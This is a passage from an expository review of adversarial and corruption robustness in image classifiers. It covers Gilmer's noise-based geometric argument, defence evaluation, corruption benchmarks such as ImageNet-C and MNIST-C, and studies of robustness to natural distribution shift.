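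$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(x,E) \le \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side equals one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So when the error rate is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most this value, the same expression as in the linear case.

The theorem resembles the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Among regions with a given probability under Gaussian noise, the one with the smallest boundary is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A model with a flat boundary is therefore as robust around noisy images as any model with its error rate can be. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five models, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five were already close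 to this limit.

Under this limit, with heavy noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, the median distance can exceed 5 only if the error rate is below $10^{-15}$. On ImageNet, changes shorter than 5 can be almost invisible.

But the theorem starts from a typical noisy image, and the clean image is not typical. It sits at the centre of the cloud, about 5.54 from nearly every noisy copy in the CIFAR-10 example. Suppose a model errs only on inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, and the median noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, which is consistent with the theorem. Yet the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. A trained network is unlikely to have such a contrived error set, but the example shows that the theorem alone does not establish the claim about clean images, which also depends on the measurements of near-flat boundaries.

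### Where the two kinds of robustness come apart

The adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception. It resists small changes to every pixel but does worse in noise than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, it scored 78.2% and the ordinary network 96.9%. With "pepper" noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its input. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network that first rounds each pixel to one or the other can cancel any change of up to 0.3. Rounding is far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

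On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images and adversarial training both increased the noise level that a model could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Noise training did not eliminate errors in noise. A model trained with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

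Researchers now call the share of random changes that leave a model's output the same its *probabilistic robustness* (*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, 2025). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that in one simple setting, linear regression on Gaussian data, the performance a model must give up on unchanged inputs to withstand most random changes vanishes as the dimension grows, but the performance it must give up to withstand the worst change does not.

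The half-space picture leads to the same conclusion. If the nearest error in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is at distance $d$, random noise of total length $d$ has a standard deviation of only $d/55$ in the direction of that error, so reaching it would take a 55-standard-deviation event. Good results in noise as small as the $\ell_p$ ball are therefore almost no evidence about the worst case inside the ball, and the noise has to be much larger to be informative. Similarly, training on small random changes improves probabilistic robustness but leaves worst-case robustness near zero, according to a 2021 result cited in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

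In the slides for his talk, Gilmer also asks why anyone is trying to "defend" against the nearest error, and calls the distance to it "not a useful measure of robustness". If boundaries were always flat, that distance would add no information beyond the error rate in noise, which is far easier to measure. It does add some on MNIST and, to a lesser extent, for adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. Whether this information is useful depends on the purpose. As Goodfellow had objected, an attacker who can follow the gradient cares little about how much volume the errors fill.

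### Noise as a check on defences

The link with noise let researchers catch bad defences by adding noise to test images and counting errors, without designing a stronger attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already discredited, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising, and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which their inventors could have discovered with the same test. In the version published at ICML in 2019, Ford and colleagues proposed test error in noise as a practical measure for evaluating defences.

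This check works well as a warning sign, because random sampling still finds errors that a defence has only hidden from gradient-based attacks. But it can't replace an attack, because the MNIST network would fail it despite being robust inside the ball, and a model trained on noise could pass with little worst-case robustness. Gaussian noise is also only one kind of corruption, and adversarial training makes models less robust to some others, such as fog.

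### Vulnerability without test error

Gilmer's theorem has no consequences for a model that makes no errors. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extended earlier work by Bhagoji and others to derive limits that hold even then. Suppose there are two classes and we pair each example of one with an example of the other. If an attacker can move both members of a pair to the same point, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong there. More such pairs mean a higher minimum error rate under attack for any classifier. This vulnerability comes from how close the classes are to each other, not from test error.

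This is a sound objection to the idea that vulnerability always comes from ordinary errors. It is weaker for tiny changes to images, because different classes are seldom that close. In Goodfellow's MNIST example, different digits (excluding 1s) are too far apart in $\ell_\infty$ for an attacker limited to 0.3 to make any pair meet. Dohmatob's explicit bound for classes that each cluster around a centre applies only if the attacker's budget is at least the distance between the two centres.

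Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, showed that a suitable method can separate the two spheres almost perfectly. Their method links any two data points that are closer than a set threshold. In many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. With a threshold slightly above 1.41, the method links all the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. It then computes features from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links. Those features take one value on nearly the whole inner sphere and another on nearly the whole outer one, even after a small perturbation.

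Garg and colleagues' result is compatible with the theorem. Their method's error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension $n$, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$ and cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, and the theorem no longer forces errors to be close. Their guarantee also covers only perturbations of up to about 0.04, while the ordinary network's errors lay at 0.18. Still, their result shows that high dimension alone doesn't make a task hopeless. Gilmer and colleagues had found the same with a network whose form suited the task. With enough data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

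### Dimension in real images

Later theorems extended the sphere result to other distributions, but they generally assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on pictures of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. They found that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their estimates, one of the best-known bounds gave a probability below zero, which rules nothing out.

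Yet attacks did become easier at higher resolution. When the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool 90% of correctly classified images fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the AI-generated ones. These figures compare the most robust model at each resolution. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total Euclidean length of the change grew. If the nearest error had stayed at a fixed distance, as the half-space formula predicts for a fixed error rate at a fixed noise level, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

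Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the models. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to images that a network confidently assigns to a given class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions and looked like noise to a person. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes.

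This is an attempt to explain why models err in noise, which Gilmer's account leaves open. The half-space formula takes the error rate in noise as given and predicts how near the errors are, and his slides mark the cause of the errors in noise only with "???". Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 by the same measure. That is a correlation, so the lower dimension could be a by-product of robust training rather than the reason it works. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

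## Distribution shift as the problem to study, and the benchmarks for it

When Gilmer and colleagues criticised the standard rules in 2018, they also suggested a different test. Researchers would train a model on some families of changes that leave an image's content intact, then test it on other such families. The held-out families stand in for changes that the model's designers did not foresee.

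Holding some families back matters because a network can often learn to handle one kind of random change by training on it. Networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, can read them better than people can, but this is little evidence that they could read text distorted in a new way. In the 2018 paper, this kind of test is "more reliable, if still limited" compared with measuring accuracy under the worst attack.

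Gilmer made distribution shift the main subject of his Stanford talk in early 2020. One slide, titled "The Biggest Lie in Machine Learning", shows the words "Independent Identically Distributed" and a list of standard datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. He thought that scores on i.i.d. test sets greatly overstate how well a model will work in the real world. In one of his examples, developers train a medical model on high-quality images taken in controlled settings and then deploy it on phone cameras. The model's test score may be badly misleading even though nobody is attacking the model.

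### Superficial correlations and image frequencies

Gilmer argues that a model learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including patterns that people consider superficial. In the talk, an imaginary model tells apples from oranges by checking whether the photo has more red pixels than orange ones. It scores 100% on the i.i.d. test set, but it would call a green apple an orange.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* examines this idea by splitting images into frequencies, the wave patterns that add up to form a picture. Low frequencies make up gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies make up fine detail. The researchers trained and tested ImageNet models on pictures with either the high or the low frequencies removed. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a model still classified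 more than 30% of them correctly. With only the highest frequencies left, people could see almost nothing, and a model classified about 50% correctly. Photographs evidently contain a lot of predictive information that people don't use, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from using it.

Next, the researchers added a single wave of fixed size to each CIFAR-10 test image and measured the error rate at each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise, or by adversarial training, did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest ones. Both methods seem to teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. These networks therefore handle random noise better, since it disturbs fine detail more, but do worse on fog and low contrast, which mostly disturb broad patterns.

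The table gives their accuracy (in percent) on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | Impulse noise | Pixelation | Fog | Low contrast | All 15 corruptions | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 73 | 90 | 82 | 77 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 83 | 90 | 72 | 57 | 83 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 69 | 85 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 108 |
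| AutoAugment | 86 | 71 | 95 | 95 | 86 | 64 |

The last column is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is the model's error rate on each corruption divided by the ordinary network's, averaged over the corruptions and multiplied by 100. Whether adversarial training helps against corruptions depends partly on how one averages, because it gives higher average accuracy than ordinary training but a worse mCE. The ordinary network's error rate in fog is only about 10%, so the adversarially trained network's 27% counts as nearly a threefold increase.

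Gilmer and his co-authors repeatedly illustrate the harm with a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, but they do not always attribute it to the same corruption. The detailed results of Ford and colleagues show that it occurred at the most severe level of low contrast. In the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks mistakenly attributed the contrast figures to fog in their comment in Distill, but this hardly affects their argument because the fall in fog was slightly larger. The average harm is smaller and depends on the comparison. Over all five severities of low contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 15 points in the results of Ford and colleagues but by only 5 in the table above, where the ordinary network did worse.

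The frequency explanation also failed one direct test. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. As they had expected, the network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but it did worse on fog itself, scoring 46% at the highest severity compared with 74% for an ordinary network. They suggest that so much of a photograph's content is in low frequencies that a network can't simply learn to ignore disturbances there. The explanation therefore works well for noise and blur, but it doesn't show how to make networks robust to fog.

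Training with more varied image changes worked better. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training. Its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images, and the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes both. It still beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Gilmer and five co-authors, including Hendrycks, then developed AugMix, which randomly combines simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colour levels. It also penalises the model when its predictions differ between versions of the same picture. In his talk, Gilmer listed AugMix as the best method so far on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.

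### The exchange in Distill

In 2019, a group at MIT that included Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry gave a related explanation of adversarial examples. They altered each training image slightly so that a network would mistake it for another class, then labelled it as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images could classify unaltered test images. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the group conclude that the tiny changes contain patterns that help predict the class. They call these patterns "non-robust features" because an attacker can flip them with a small perturbation.

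Gilmer and Hendrycks replied that this was a special case of a principle already familiar from work on distribution shift, namely that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations. The filtered photographs showed the same thing without any attack. Gilmer and Hendrycks urged researchers to stop concentrating on small gradient-based perturbations and to build harder, more varied test sets.

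Engstrom and colleagues agreed that $\ell_p$-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. But they were studying "human-alignment", meaning whether models rely on the same features as people. Changes too small for people to notice are useful for studying that, whether or not any attacker would use them. They also argued that the principle was less familiar than claimed, since most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better models.

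The two groups disagreed more about what to study than about how models behave. Gilmer's geometric argument does not explain why models make errors in noise. Superficial correlations offer a reason, since noise can destroy the patterns that a model relies on. However, the MIT group accepted that some adversarial examples come from overfitting or from high-dimensional geometry of the kind in Gilmer's sphere theorem, rather than from useful features.

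### Benchmarks of corrupted images

Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C without Gilmer. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated weather and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels.

Ford and colleagues found an unintended extra shift in ImageNet-C, whose published images are saved as JPEG files. A network they had trained on noisy images scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they generated the noise themselves, but 10% on the published images. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. This is an example of the brittleness Gilmer was describing, but it also shows that a corruption benchmark can mislead. For the most severe fog, training on noise lowered accuracy by 11 points on freshly generated images, but appeared to lower it by less than 3 on the published files.

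Gilmer's own benchmark, *MNIST-C*, applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. He and Norman Mu chose them from a list of 31, looking for varied and realistic changes that fool models but leave the digit readable. An ordinary network's error rate rose from 0.8% on clean digits to 8.8% on the benchmark. Three adversarially trained networks had error rates of 19% to 21%. On brightened digits, one of them had an accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing, while the ordinary network's was 97%. Mu and Gilmer were not very surprised, because such defences can learn to round pixel values on MNIST. Adversarial training had better results on CIFAR-10-C.

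They also tried the 2018 idea of held-out transformations. They trained the ordinary network further on 30 of the 31 corruptions, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% when they trained on all 31. The effect varied widely between corruptions. Training on the other 30 raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56% to 87% but lowered accuracy on digits crossed by an inverted stripe from 91% to 75%.

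*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) confirms that adversarial training does badly on MNIST-C, but reports clear gains from training on random noise. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) still cites both MNIST-C and the paper that introduced ImageNet-C.

### Unfamiliar attacks and smaller balls

Unlike benchmarks of random corruptions, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests models against an attacker, using attacks held out of training. It cites Gilmer's security paper on the point that real attackers do not restrict themselves to small $\ell_p$ changes. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six attacks, including fog and snow, each optimized to do as much damage as possible. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as models trained specifically against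 each attack.

An ordinary network scored 14.0. Adversarial training inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of 4 pixel levels raised this to 42.3, so the training also helped against quite different attacks. But when Kang and colleagues enlarged the ball to 32 levels, the score against those other attacks fell to 31.8, even though the model's score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found a similar pattern for random corruptions. Earlier researchers had mostly tested published models without adjusting the perturbation radius used in training. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network scored 74.5% and one adversarially trained at the usual radius of 8/255 scored 73.8%. Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 raised the score to 82.7%.

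This undermines any general claim that adversarial training harms corruption robustness, but it supports Gilmer's narrower point that the model with the best $\ell_p$ robustness need not be the best one under distribution shift. The improvement was small on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best adversarially trained model scored 48.4%, less than a point above ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training still lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues also achieved the gain without an attack, by adding Gaussian noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images in each batch. That network scored 85.0%, slightly above their best adversarially trained one.

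### Do the gains carry over to natural shifts?

Corrupted images are appealing largely because they are easy to make, but a designer cares about the changes that occur when a model is in use. If robustness to artificial corruptions doesn't predict robustness to those changes, the benchmarks have the same weakness that Gilmer saw in the $\ell_p$ ball.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their natural shifts used unmodified pictures, including video frames, objects in unusual settings, and ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected to reproduce the original.

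More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so a higher score on shifted data may just reflect a better model. To separate the two, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models trained without any special method for robustness. The curve predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is how far it rises above that prediction:

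$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. On ImageNetV2, the curve fitted the 78 models almost perfectly.

Among the other models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For $\ell_p$ attacks, the correlation was −0.05. One model trained on images with exaggerated colours lost only 1 point of accuracy on such images, while an ordinary model lost 12. But on video frames it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19, so it had learned to handle little beyond that one corruption. Training on much more data was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, the drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

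One result favours measuring robustness within the $\ell_p$ ball. When Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, $\ell_p$ robustness predicted effective robustness better than average corruption robustness did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.65 respectively on one of the two video sets. But the adversarially trained models were less accurate to begin with, and on average still got fewer of those frames right than ordinary models.

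Gilmer co-authored the reply to an early version of this work. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A standard network had an error rate of 7.9% on photographs of these objects and 63.9% on the renditions. AugMix lowered the error rate on renditions to 58.9%. Adding DeepAugment, a new method that distorts training pictures by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network, lowered it to 53.2%. The researchers also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that had helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

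They called this a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks and pointed to a weakness in the evidence against those benchmarks. By one estimate, correcting for a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built reduces the accuracy drop on it from 11–14% to 3.6%. That would make ImageNetV2 a less demanding test of natural shift than it had seemed.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their own tests. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions still correlated only weakly (0.35) with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but the correlation was 0.76 among models that used neither adversarial training nor extra data. DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-R about 11 points above the prediction, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on the objects in unusual settings. Corruption benchmarks therefore seem useful for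 predicting performance on natural changes that resemble corruptions, such as blur and altered texture, but of little use for many others.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own data. They trained models to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The error rate changed little with older cameras or earlier years, but it rose from 27% to 57% on French shopfronts. AugMix, the best of the four kinds of data augmentation they tried, lowered the French error rate by only about one percentage point.
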